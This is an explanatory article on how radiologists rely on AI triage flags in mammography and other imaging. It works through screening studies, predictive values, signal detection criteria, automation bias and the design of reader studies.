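# How clinicians' reliance on AI triage flags changes with accuracy, recall rate and disease prevalence

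## What is an AI triage flag, and what does it mean to rely on one?

An AI triage flag is a mark that a computer program puts on a medical case, such as an X-ray or a scan, to identify it as suspicious or urgent. The program has learned to recognise signs of disease from large collections of earlier images. An unmarked case is called a non-flag. In most current uses, a clinician still decides what happens to the patient and can follow or overrule the program's output. Reliance means how far the clinician's decision follows that output.

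How much a clinician should rely on AI flags depends on how often they are right, and in screening most of them can be wrong even when the program is good. Suppose a program flags one woman in ten in a population where one in 150 has breast cancer. Even if it catches every cancer, more than nine in ten of its flags fall on healthy women. A radiologist would gain nothing from the program by ignoring its flags, but acting on all of them would send many healthy women for needless tests. Most of the research on how clinicians handle this problem comes from breast screening.

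### The path of one mammogram

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes how Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm handles mammograms. The hospital takes two views of each breast. Two radiologists each call the examination normal or abnormal without seeing the other's verdict. If both call it normal, the woman receives a negative result. If either calls it abnormal, the case goes to a consensus discussion, in which two radiologists (not necessarily the same two) review the images together and decide whether to recall her for further tests. Those tests begin with more detailed imaging. If the suspicion remains, a doctor takes a biopsy and a pathologist makes the diagnosis.

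Dembrower and colleagues added an AI to this path as a further reader. The program, Insight MMG from the South Korean company Lunit, scores each image for how abnormal it looks, and the highest score becomes the examination's score. An examination is flagged if its score is above a threshold, which people must choose. The investigators tested the program on 6,625 earlier examinations and chose 53.4, the level at which the AI and one radiologist together would find 2% more cancers than two radiologists. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used the same program with a threshold of 40, which an earlier study had chosen so that the AI would clear as many healthy women as the average radiologist does. An examination that scored 45 would therefore be flagged in the second study but not in the first.

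In Stockholm, 55,581 women were screened with the AI in place, and at least one of the three readers flagged 6,002 of them. After consensus discussions, about seven in ten of these cases were dismissed and 1,716 women were recalled, of whom 414 had a biopsy and 269 had cancer. A recalled woman without cancer is a false positive. Nearly all women who are not recalled are healthy, but a few are later diagnosed with an interval cancer. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, define interval cancers as those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose between two screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. They tend to be more aggressive than other breast cancers, and screening programmes try to keep their number low.

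Other countries use different procedures. In the German programme, at least three radiologists join the consensus discussion: the two first readers and a head radiologist. British programmes call this stage arbitration, and local rules differ. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, studied one London centre that arbitrates only when the two readers disagree and another that also arbitrates when both want to recall the patient. In the United States, a single radiologist usually reads the mammogram, so there is no second reader to catch a mistake.

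### Three places for the AI

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviews 13 studies covering about a million examinations and groups the uses of AI into three types. The AI can act as an independent reader, sort cases by risk, or show its findings to the radiologist as support. Clinicians rely on the AI differently in each case.

An AI used as an independent reader either replaces one of the two radiologists or serves as a third reader. The Stockholm radiologists could not see its output during their first reading, so they could not rely on it then. They saw its scores and outlines only in the consensus discussion, where relying on the AI means recalling a woman because it flagged her. Some proposed designs skip that discussion and recall every woman flagged by either the AI or the single radiologist, so nobody can overrule a false alarm.

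Sorting changes how much human attention a case gets. The largest test is the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), which randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the program Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also put an extra label on roughly the top 1%, and the investigators told the radiologists to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false positive.

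Radiologists in MASAI could see the AI's risk score in their worklist before they opened the images. The investigators wanted the score to influence them, an effect they call a "beneficial bias". Radiologists would raise fewer false alarms in the low-risk group, knowing that cancer is rare there, and miss fewer cancers in the high-risk group, knowing that it is common. The screening programme also relies on the AI, because it uses low scores to assign most women one reader instead of two before any radiologist looks at the images. Other designs clear the lowest-risk examinations with no human reading. These designs rely entirely on the absence of a flag, so the people who set the threshold decide every such case in advance.

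In the third use, the radiologist sees the AI's findings while reading the examination. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites where radiologists could choose to read with a program called Vara MG. The program tagged examinations as "normal" in the worklist if it rated them highly unsuspicious. If the radiologist judged an examination unsuspicious but the program rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert showed the suspect region, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the suggestion.

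Real systems often mix these uses. In MASAI, the AI sorted examinations by risk and also supported readers of the higher-risk ones, who could switch on marks around suspicious spots at the end of their reading.

### Measuring how often the answers are right

The published counts from the AI-supported half of MASAI are enough to complete a table for 53,043 women. Hernström and colleagues report the recalls, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of interval cancers. The remaining cells can be calculated by subtraction.

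| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 338 | 772 | 1,110 |
| Not recalled | 82 | 51,851 | 51,933 |
| Total | 420 | 52,623 | 53,043 |

Six measures come out of this table:

- Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of all the women who have cancer: 420 of 53,043, or 0.8%.
- Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the radiologists recalled: 338 of 420, or 80.5%.
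- Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom they did not recall: 51,851 of 52,623, or 98.5%.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of recalled women who have cancer: 338 of 1,110, or 30.5%.
- Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of women not recalled who are free of cancer: 51,851 of 51,933, or 99.8%.
- Recall rate is the share of all screened women whom the radiologists recalled: 1,110 of 53,043, or 2.1%.

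Machine-learning papers use "recall" to mean sensitivity, which is 80.5% in the table above. The recall rate in the same table, the share of women called back, is 2.1%. From here on, "recall" always refers to calling women back.

Sensitivity and specificity measure how often readers are right about patients who do or do not have the disease. A radiologist looking at a flag doesn't yet know the patient's true condition, so the predictive values, which measure how often a positive or negative verdict is correct, are more relevant. By Bayes' rule, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, the same program has a lower PPV where disease is rarer. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues gave their radiologists a set of mammograms in which half the women had cancer, and 95% of the AI's flags in that set were correct. That percentage would be lower in ordinary screening, where far fewer women have cancer.

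Researchers can compute the same measures for the AI alone, for a single radiologist or for the whole path, and the results differ widely. In Stockholm, 4.5% of the women flagged by any reader had cancer, compared with 15.7% of those recalled after the consensus discussion. The discussion recalled only some of the flagged women, so the recall rate was 3.1%, while the flagging rate (the share of cases that a reader or the AI marks before any joint decision) was 10.8% for the three readers together.

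Sensitivity also depends on how long researchers wait for missed cancers to appear. Warren and colleagues report a sensitivity of about 48% for two human readers with arbitration. This is far below the MASAI figure because they followed women for 39 months and also counted cancers found at the next screening round. The Stockholm study could not measure absolute sensitivity because only women with a positive reading had further tests.

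### Following a flag and following its absence

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, split reliance into two behaviours. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (Drnec, Marathe and colleagues, 2016) reviews this work. Compliance is acting on an alarm when it sounds. The second behaviour is taking silence to mean that all is well. Researchers call this "reliance" too, but this section calls it "reliance on a non-flag" for clarity. A radiologist screening mammograms complies by treating a flagged one as suspicious, and relies on a non-flag by treating an unflagged one as clear.

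Compliance with alarms and reliance on silence respond to different failures. Drnec and colleagues report that frequent false alarms weaken compliance, because people start to check each alarm before acting on it. (In hospital wards, where alerts may come all day, this decline is called alert fatigue.) Frequent misses weaken reliance on silence, because people go back to watching for themselves. A lower threshold gives more false alarms and fewer misses, so it could well weaken compliance while strengthening reliance on silence, and a single score for "reliance" would hide the change.

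The German data show both behaviours. Radiologists saw the safety-net alert for 2,233 examinations and accepted it for 1,077 (48%). This acceptance rate is a fairly clean measure of compliance, because the alert appeared only after the radiologist had judged the examination unsuspicious, so accepting it meant changing that judgement. The accepted alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

Reliance on the "normal" tag is much harder to infer from the counts, because radiologists cleared these mammograms at almost the same rate with or without the tag on the screen. Among women screened with AI support, 5.2% of the examinations tagged "normal" went to a consensus discussion. The program also classified the examinations of women screened without AI support but kept the results hidden from the radiologists. Of the examinations it rated normal in that group, 5.1% went to a consensus discussion. The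 comparison is rough, since radiologists chose when to use the program and in many cases only one of the two readers used it. Still, agreement with an AI is weak evidence of reliance on it when most cases are plainly healthy and radiologists would clear them anyway.

Over-reliance means following the AI more than its accuracy in that setting warrants, and under-reliance means following it less than that. In calibrated reliance, the clinician follows each kind of output, flag or non-flag, about as much as its past accuracy warrants. If an AI has a low PPV and a high NPV, its flags warrant considerable doubt and its non-flags little, so a radiologist who trusted both equally would trust the flags too much or the non-flags too little.

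Automation bias is a form of over-reliance. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), defines it as a tendency to favour an AI's decisions over human ones, and warns that fatigue and short staffing may make it worse. A stricter definition is more useful for research. It counts only cases in which a clinician follows a wrong AI output but would have judged correctly alone. This excludes mistakes the clinician would have made anyway, such as overlooking a faint tumour that the AI also missed.

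Under-reliance is just as hard to establish from a single case. In the study by Warren and colleagues, pairs of readers arbitrated British cases in which Google's AI had replaced the second reader. They rejected most of its false alarms, but they also overruled it on 93 women who had cancer or were found to have it later, 80 of them between screens or at the next round. Experts had marked the tumour's position for 84 of these women, and the AI had put its box in the wrong place for 36 of them. Readers who looked where the box was had good reason to reject the flag, even though it was right about the woman.

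The MASAI radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women with the extra label, despite the instruction to recall all but the obvious false positives. Hernström and colleagues credit this freedom to dismiss flags with keeping false positives down. Whether the radiologists dismissed too many flags depends on how many of the other 61% had cancer, which the recall percentage does not measure.

### Trust and reliance

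Trust is an attitude, the feeling that a system will do the job it was built for, whereas reliance is a behavior. Drnec and colleagues found only a loose link between the two, although early research on automation had assumed that one follows from the other. They cite people who reported high trust in an automated system but switched to manual control, and others who reported low trust but relied on a poor system anyway, particularly under a heavy workload. Perceived risk and confidence in one's own skill also affect the choice, so a radiologist who thinks highly of an AI may still rely on her own reading if she has more confidence in it.

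In screening, radiologists may also follow or overrule the program for reasons other than how much they trust it. They may doubt the program but recall a woman with the extra label because the protocol calls for it, or admire the program but overrule it because other evidence points the other way. Many of the 93 women in the British study had earlier mammograms on file, and for about two-thirds of those women the readers said the older images had changed their decision.

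A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for a record of decisions, and inferring trust from decisions is no safer. In MASAI, the gain in cancer detection over ordinary screening was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists became used to reading with the AI and perhaps came to trust it more as tests on recalled women confirmed its findings. That may be so, but the gain could also have risen because the radiologists got better at telling the AI's correct marks from its incorrect ones, without trusting it more.

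## How much weight does a flag deserve?

To judge whether a radiologist relies too much on AI, researchers need to know how much she should have relied on it. An ideal radiologist would start with the probability of cancer given that the AI did or didn't flag the case, combine it with what she sees in the images, and weigh the harm of each kind of mistake. Real radiologists don't calculate this way, but researchers can use the calculation as a standard to measure them against.

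### The same AI at three prevalences

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues gave their radiologists an AI that, on its own, flagged 261 of the 379 women with cancer and 15 of the 379 healthy women. Its sensitivity was therefore 69% and its specificity 96%.

Suppose 10,000 women come for screening and 0.7% of them, or 70 women, have cancer. The AI flags 69% of these, about 48. It also flags 4% of the 9,930 healthy women, about 397. Only 48 of its 445 flags are right, so the PPV of a flag is 11%. Bayes' rule puts the same steps into two formulas:

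PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

NPV = [specificity × (1 − prevalence)] ÷ [specificity × (1 − prevalence) + (1 − sensitivity) × prevalence]

The table applies them to 10,000 women at three prevalences.

| Prevalence | Women with cancer flagged | Healthy women flagged | PPV of a flag | NPV of a non-flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,450 of 5,000 | 200 of 5,000 | 95% | 76% |
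| 10% | 690 of 1,000 | 360 of 9,000 | 66% | 97% |
| 0.7% | 48 of 70 | 397 of 9,930 | 11% | 99.8% |

The AI is the same in all three rows. In an enriched reader study where half the women have cancer, a radiologist can trust almost every flag, but the absence of a flag should hardly reassure her, because one unflagged woman in four has cancer. In screening, about one flag in nine is right and only one unflagged woman in 440 has cancer. Habits of relying on the AI that suit one setting would therefore be badly wrong in the other.

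Likelihood ratios separate what the AI contributes from what the prevalence contributes. The likelihood ratio of a flag is the AI's flagging rate among women with cancer divided by its flagging rate among healthy women: 0.69 ÷ 0.04, or about 17. For a non-flag it is 0.31 ÷ 0.96, or about 0.32. Bayes' rule then needs only one multiplication:

odds of cancer after the output = odds before it × likelihood ratio

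At a prevalence of 0.7%, the odds of disease are 1 to 142 before a flag and about 1 to 8 after one. At a prevalence of 50%, they are 1 to 1 before a flag and 17 to 1 after. The flag is equally strong evidence in both cases, since it multiplies the odds by 17, but it supports different conclusions because the starting odds differ.

These figures are imprecise because the specificity depends on only 15 false flags. With 10 false flags, the PPV at 0.7% prevalence would have been about 16%, and with 20 it would have been about 8%. The table also uses the same sensitivity and specificity at every prevalence. This is reasonable when the women come from the same screening population, but less so in a clinic for women with symptoms, whose tumours may be larger and easier to detect.

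A program's sensitivity is also easy to mistake for its PPV, especially when someone calls the sensitivity "accuracy". In *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024) asked volunteers to search 200 mammograms, 12 of which contained a cancer. In the most accurate version of the task, red boxes marked 10 of the 12 cancers, an "accuracy" of 83%. But boxes also appeared on 47 healthy mammograms and on the wrong spot in one with cancer, so only 10 of the 58 boxes marked a cancer, a PPV of 17%.

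### Telling cases apart and drawing the line

Signal detection theory describes readers and AI systems in the same terms. It assumes that each mammogram gives the reader some amount of evidence for cancer, and that these amounts form one bell curve for mammograms with cancer and another for those without. The curve for cancer has a higher average, but the two overlap. The reader says "cancer" when the evidence exceeds a cut-off she has chosen.

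The sensitivity index, d', is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. At zero the reader is guessing. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves. A positive c means that the reader leans towards "healthy", and a negative c means that she leans towards "cancer". Researchers calculate both from the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate (1 − specificity):

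d' = z(sensitivity) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(sensitivity) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. For the example AI, z(69%) is 0.50 and z(4%) is −1.75, giving a d' of 2.25 and a c of 0.63.

Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024) point out in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* that an observer can largely choose the criterion, whereas d' depends on factors such as image quality and the observer's eyesight. Similarly, an AI's users can change its threshold in a moment, but making it better at telling cancer from healthy tissue takes a better program.

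If the threshold is lowered until the AI flags 10% of healthy women instead of 4%, and d' stays at 2.25, c falls to 0.16 and sensitivity rises to 83%. Among 10,000 screened women, the AI now flags 58 of the 70 cancers but also 993 healthy women. The PPV of a flag halves to about 5.5%, while the NPV of a non-flag rises slightly to 99.9%. A flag is now weaker evidence of cancer, because its likelihood ratio drops from 17 to 8, while a non-flag is stronger evidence against cancer, with a likelihood ratio of 0.19 instead of 0.32.

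Lowering the threshold finds ten more cancers but adds almost 600 false alarms, so a woman flagged only because of the lower threshold has less than a 2% chance of cancer. Her flag looks the same as that of a woman with a very high score, and showing the score as well would let clinicians tell them apart.

The assumption that d' stays fixed is only approximately true. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* reports that airport screeners' d' fell when they were merely told to call bags suspicious more readily. The results fitted a model with bell curves of unequal width. If the AI's scores followed the same pattern, the lower threshold would raise its sensitivity to about 78%, not 83%.

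### The best criterion without an AI

The best criterion depends on how common the disease is and how much worse one mistake is than the other. In the notation used here, the formula that Maniscalco and colleagues derive is:

best c = ln[ (1 − prevalence) ÷ prevalence × cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss ] ÷ d'

where ln is the natural logarithm. Rarer disease raises the criterion, and costlier misses lower it.

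Maniscalco and colleagues also stress that a criterion is optimal only for a stated goal. Take a radiologist with a d' of 2 who screens women at 0.7% prevalence. If she wanted only to be right as often as possible, she would weigh missed cancers and needless recalls equally and set c at about 2.5. She would be right more than 99% of the time but find only 7% of the cancers. If she considered one missed cancer as bad as 50 needless recalls, her best c would be 0.52. She would then recall 68% of the women with cancer and 6% of the healthy ones. The figure of 50 is illustrative, since the right ratio is a judgement about harm that accuracy studies cannot determine.

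### How a flag should move the criterion

An AI's output changes the chance of cancer before the radiologist weighs her own evidence, so her criterion should change with it. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019), the ideal user replaces the prevalence in the formula with the chance of disease given the AI's output. That chance is the PPV after a flag and 1 − NPV after a non-flag. The radiologist with a d' of 2 therefore needs two criteria, shown here for the AI at its original threshold.

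| | Chance of cancer before she weighs the images | Best c | Women with cancer recalled | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.7% | 0.52 | 68% | 6% |
| After a flag | 11% | −0.90 | 97% | 46% |
| After a non-flag | 0.2% | 1.09 | 47% | 2% |

If the AI flags a woman's images, the clinician should recall her unless the images look at least six times more typical of a healthy breast than of cancer. If the AI doesn't flag them, the clinician should recall her only if they look about nine times more typical of cancer. Among 10,000 women, following these rules would raise the number of cancers found from 48 to 57 and cut false alarms from about 640 to 360, provided the clinician's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's.

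*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) calls this the contingent criterion model and credits it to Robinson and Sorkin (1985). In the experiments it reviews, people moved their criteria in the right direction but usually not far enough.

Researchers can measure reliance by the distance between the two criteria. A reader who ignores the AI uses one criterion throughout, so the distance is zero. In the example, the ideal distance is about 2. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, divide the distance a person uses by the ideal distance. A ratio above 1 means the person trusts the aid too much, and a ratio below 1 means too little.

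The ideal distance depends only on the AI's likelihood ratios and the reader's own skill. Prevalence and how bad each kind of error is don't affect it, because they move both criteria up or down together. Douer and Meyer tested volunteers on a factory-inspection task with an aid whose d' was 2.3. The ideal distance was 3.9 for people with a d' of 1, but only 1.7 for people as good as the aid, whose own evidence was better. The less skilled group used a distance of 2.0, so they relied on the aid much less than they should have.

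The distance between the two criteria can be right even when both are misplaced, for example when someone follows flags too readily and trusts non-flags too little. Researchers therefore also need to compare each criterion with its own ideal value.

### When a recall is right although the flag is probably false

A flag with a PPV of 11% is wrong eight times out of nine, yet recalling the woman may still be the right decision. Recall is worthwhile when the chance of cancer multiplied by the cost of a miss exceeds the chance of no cancer multiplied by the cost of a false alarm. This gives a break-even probability:

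break-even chance of cancer = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If missing a cancer is 50 times as bad as a needless recall, the break-even probability of cancer is about 2%. The flag alone justifies recall if the ratio is above about eight. A radiologist who put the ratio at five would not recall the woman unless the images themselves raised suspicion. Two radiologists could therefore agree that a flag is probably false and disagree about recall without either misjudging the AI.

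For the same reason, the AI's best threshold depends on who acts on its flags. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled operators who check automatic alarms in settings such as cockpits and power plants. They found that the alarm setting that works best for the machine alone, which designers usually choose, does not give the best results for human and machine together.

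The screening example has the same property. If each false alarm counts as 1 and each missed cancer as 50, lowering the AI's threshold as before would raise the weighted error total per 10,000 women from about 1,480 to 1,580 when the AI decides alone. With the ideal radiologist checking every case, the same change would lower the total from about 1,010 to 960, because she would dismiss most of the extra false alarms. Real radiologists may not adjust so well to the extra flags, in which case the advantage could disappear.

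### When the AI and the reader make the same mistakes

All these gains assume that the AI's output is independent of what the radiologist sees, both among women with cancer and among healthy women. Even then, the benefit is limited. Meyer and Kuchar calculate that a person and an aid who each have a d' of 1 can reach about 1.3 together. If the person's d' stays at 1, the pair reaches only 1.08 with an aid at 0.5, and 2.06 with an aid at 2, which is barely better than the aid alone. An aid adds most when it is about as good as its user. If the two differ greatly in skill, even moderate over-trust or under-trust can make the pair perform worse than the better one alone.

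The benefit shrinks further when the AI and the radiologist make the same mistakes. Without the AI, the radiologist in the example would clear 22 women with cancer and about 9,300 healthy women. If her mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, the AI would flag 15 of those 22 cancers and about 370 of the healthy women, so a flag on a woman she had cleared would have a PPV of 4%. That is above the 2% break-even point, so she should change her mind. But if tumours hidden in dense tissue are hard for both of them to detect, and the AI flags only 30% of the cancers she misses, the PPV falls below 2% and she would be right to stand by her own reading.

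Shared false alarms have a similar effect. A harmless cyst, for example, may look suspicious to both the radiologist and the AI. If the AI flags 20% rather than 4% of the healthy women whose images already worry her, the likelihood ratio of a flag among such women drops from 17 to about 3.5. Multiplying her estimate of the odds of cancer by 17 would then count the same evidence twice. She needs a ratio that compares women with and without cancer whose images look alike to her. In the extreme case, if the AI flags exactly the women she would have recalled anyway, she learns nothing from its flags.

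Few published accuracy figures include this ratio, but the German safety-net alerts hint at it. About 9% of these alerts led to a cancer diagnosis after a radiologist had judged the examination unsuspicious, so the program and its users can't always have made the same mistakes.

A radiologist is less likely to share the AI's mistakes when she has information the AI lacks. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues withheld earlier mammograms and biopsy history from both the AI and their readers, so both judged the same images. The radiologists who originally screened these women knew the women's biopsy history and any symptoms they reported.

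### The mistakes of an ideal reader

Some studies judge reliance by whether each cue turned out to be correct. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of undersea threat detection, counts every accepted false cue as misuse of the automation and every rejected true cue as disuse. By this standard, calibrated use means zero misuse and zero disuse. Only someone who could always tell true cues from false ones would achieve that, and they wouldn't need the cues. The ideal radiologist in the example accepts 46% of the false flags and rejects 3% of the true ones, so she would score high on misuse.

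She would also show automation bias under the strict definition. The AI fails to flag 22 of the 70 cancers. She would have found about 15 of those 22 without the AI, but finds only 10 with it because she demands stronger evidence when it doesn't flag a case. However, she finds 14 more of the cancers that it does flag. An investigator who looked only at the five cancers she no longer finds would conclude that she relied on the AI too much, although any smaller adjustment to its non-flags would have increased the total harm from her mistakes.

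## How do reader studies measure reliance?

To compare a real radiologist with the ideal one, researchers need to know what she would have decided about each case without the AI. They can't observe her decisions with and without the AI under identical conditions, because she can read each image for the first time only once. Study designs differ mainly in how they estimate the decision she would have made without the AI.

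### Study designs

In a wash-out study, the same clinicians read the same cases with and without the AI, leaving a gap between readings so that they forget the images. In *Diagnostic effect of artificial intelligence solution for referable thoracic abnormalities*, 12 physicians read 230 chest X-rays twice, four weeks apart. Their average AUC rose from 0.861 to 0.886 with the AI. AUC is the chance that a reader finds a random diseased case more suspicious than a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Comparing each physician with herself removes the effect of differences in skill between physicians, so a small group can be enough to detect an average effect.

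The order of the sessions matters because readers may remember images or get faster or better with practice. In *The virtual reference radiologist*, every radiologist read without the AI first and with it 0 to 18 days later. Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 78.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and memory or practice could have contributed to it. Having half the readers start with the AI would have helped balance out these effects. Even then, a wash-out study can't show that the AI caused any single changed verdict, since radiologists sometimes change their minds between two readings even without it.

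In a sequential study, readers record a decision, see the AI's output and then record a second decision. Investigators can therefore link each change closely to the output, as with the German safety-net alerts. But a second look may itself change a decision, which investigators can check by having readers look again at some cases without AI output. Readers may also defend an answer they have already committed to. The design also provides little evidence about systems that show their marks from the start.

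Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, compared three designs in one experiment on chest X-rays with 227 radiologists. They varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. In the first group, 159 radiologists read each case once, with the four combinations in random order. Another 33 read every case under all four combinations, in sessions separated by a wash-out period of at least two weeks. The remaining 35 read 50 cases without the AI and then again with it. The AI's average effects were similar in all three groups. The wash-out also seems to have worked, because the radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's prediction when it was on the screen but not when they had seen it in an earlier session.

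Real AI errors can be too rare to study, so some investigators insert errors deliberately. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) had six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart. Half the patients had lung cancer. The first session had no AI. In the other three, the radiologists believed they were testing real programs, but one of the investigators had chosen every output, including eight false flags and four cancers left unflagged. Radiologists missed those four cancers in 3% of readings without the AI and in between 21% and 33% of readings with it.

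This design puts a known error on a known case, which makes the cause easier to identify. However, the investigators excluded one radiologist who had seen through the cover story, so each miss rate comes from five radiologists reading four cancers each, or 20 readings. The session without AI always came first, and the version that drew boxes around suspicious areas always came last. Invented errors may also look more or less plausible than a real program's errors.

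A study of AI errors needs a comparison without AI because the cases an AI gets wrong are often hard for people too. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) tested 69 physicians and found them less accurate on the cases the AI got wrong even when they saw no AI output. Without that comparison, mistakes the physicians would have made alone might have looked like mistakes caused by the AI.

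Investigators can also assign readers at random to work with or without the AI. No reader sees a case twice, so memory can't distort the result, but the groups must be large because radiologists vary widely in skill. The MASAI trial randomised the women being screened instead of the radiologists, so it could measure how AI support changed the number of cancers found in real practice, but not which individual decisions the AI changed.

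Records from clinical practice cover far more cases than reader studies do, and the decisions affect real patients. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs, from before and after an American health system introduced an AI. Radiologists agreed with the AI on 84% of the scans it flagged and 97% of those it didn't. They rejected about 30% of flags in the first year and about 12% by the second.

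That fall could mean that radiologists learned the flags were usually right, or that they had stopped checking them carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues mention both explanations but can't yet separate them. The developer also improved the software's interface, and the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% before the AI to 75% after. The records lack an independent diagnosis, so a disagreement doesn't show whether the radiologist or the AI was wrong. Later scans help little, because only 3.8% of patients had one within 30 days and treatment could have dissolved a clot by then.

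### One radiologist and 100 cases

A hypothetical sequential study illustrates the usual measures. A radiologist reads 100 cases, 20 of them with disease, and gives a first verdict on each. She then sees whether the AI flagged the case and gives a final verdict.

| Patient | First verdict | AI output | Cases | Final verdict: suspicious | Final verdict: clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased | Suspicious | Flag | 11 | 11 | 0 |
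| Diseased | Suspicious | Non-flag | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Diseased | Clear | Flag | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Diseased | Clear | Non-flag | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Healthy | Suspicious | Flag | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Healthy | Suspicious | Non-flag | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Healthy | Clear | Flag | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Healthy | Clear | Non-flag | 64 | 0 | 64 |

Three common measures compare her verdicts with the AI's output:

agreement = cases where her verdict matches the AI's output ÷ all cases

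compliance = flagged cases she calls suspicious ÷ all flagged cases

reliance on a non-flag = unflagged cases she calls clear ÷ all unflagged cases

Researchers usually compute these from final verdicts only. Applying the same formulas to her first verdicts shows how she would score if she ignored the AI.

| Measure | First verdicts | Final verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 79 of 100 (79%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
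| Compliance | 13 of 23 (57%) | 18 of 23 (78%) |
| Reliance on a non-flag | 66 of 77 (86%) | 72 of 77 (94%) |
| Correct verdicts | 84 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| Sensitivity | 14 of 20 (70%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| False-alarm rate | 10 of 80 (12.5%) | 7 of 80 (8.75%) |
| d' | 1.67 | 2.20 |
| c | 0.31 | 0.26 |

She agrees with the AI on 79% of the cases before it can influence her. The AI's influence is the difference between the two columns: 11 points of agreement, 21 points of compliance and 8 points of reliance on non-flags. Her d' rises clearly while c hardly changes, so the AI has helped her tell diseased cases from healthy ones without making her much more willing to call cases suspicious overall.

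Agreement is even less informative when disease is rarer. In the embolism study, radiologists and the AI agreed on 96.7% of scans. The AI flagged 10.66% of scans and radiologists diagnosed a clot in 10.25%, so they would have agreed on about 81% if both had picked scans at random at those rates. Before the AI was introduced, the diagnosis rate was almost the same, at 10.11%, which could mean that the AI influenced very few diagnoses or that it changed many in both directions. The developer supplied outputs only for scans made after the system went live, so the investigators couldn't calculate how often radiologists would have agreed with the AI without seeing its results.

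### Helpful and harmful switches

A more direct measure uses only the cases where her first verdict differed from the AI's output:

switch rate = final verdicts changed to match the AI ÷ first verdicts that differed from it

The example has 21 such cases, and she switches on 11 of them (52%). Eight switches are helpful, correcting three missed diseases and five false alarms. The other three are harmful because her first answer was right, and these match the strict definition of automation bias. The AI is right in 12 of the disagreements and wrong in nine, so she accepts 67% of its correct suggestions and 33% of its incorrect ones.

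Her accuracy rises from 84% to 89% despite the three harmful switches. If a bolder display led her to switch on five more cases, three helpfully and two harmfully, her accuracy would reach 90%, but harmful switches would rise from three to five. In a study that reported only accuracy, this would look like an improvement, although two more patients would receive a wrong verdict because of the AI.

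Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, also define reliance as the share of disagreements in which a person follows the AI. They judge over-reliance and under-reliance against the share that a rational user would follow. Suppose such a user knows the totals in the table, sees only the two verdicts on each case and wants to be right as often as possible. This user would accept all 11 non-flags on cases the radiologist found suspicious, because eight are right, and reject all ten flags on cases she cleared, because only four are right. That again gives 11 switches out of 21 and 89 correct verdicts, so by this standard the radiologist follows the AI as often as she should.

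A second radiologist with the same first verdicts could also switch 11 times, but accept all ten flags and one correct non-flag. She would be right on only 83 cases. Guo and colleagues call this a discrimination loss, because she relies on the AI to the right degree but on the wrong cases. They separate it from the loss caused by following the AI too often or too rarely, since the remedies differ. Telling a radiologist how accurate the AI is might correct how often she follows it but might not help her choose the right cases.

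This comparison, like the best criterion, depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If one missed disease is as bad as five false alarms, the first radiologist's errors total 27 and the second's total 25, so the second did slightly better.

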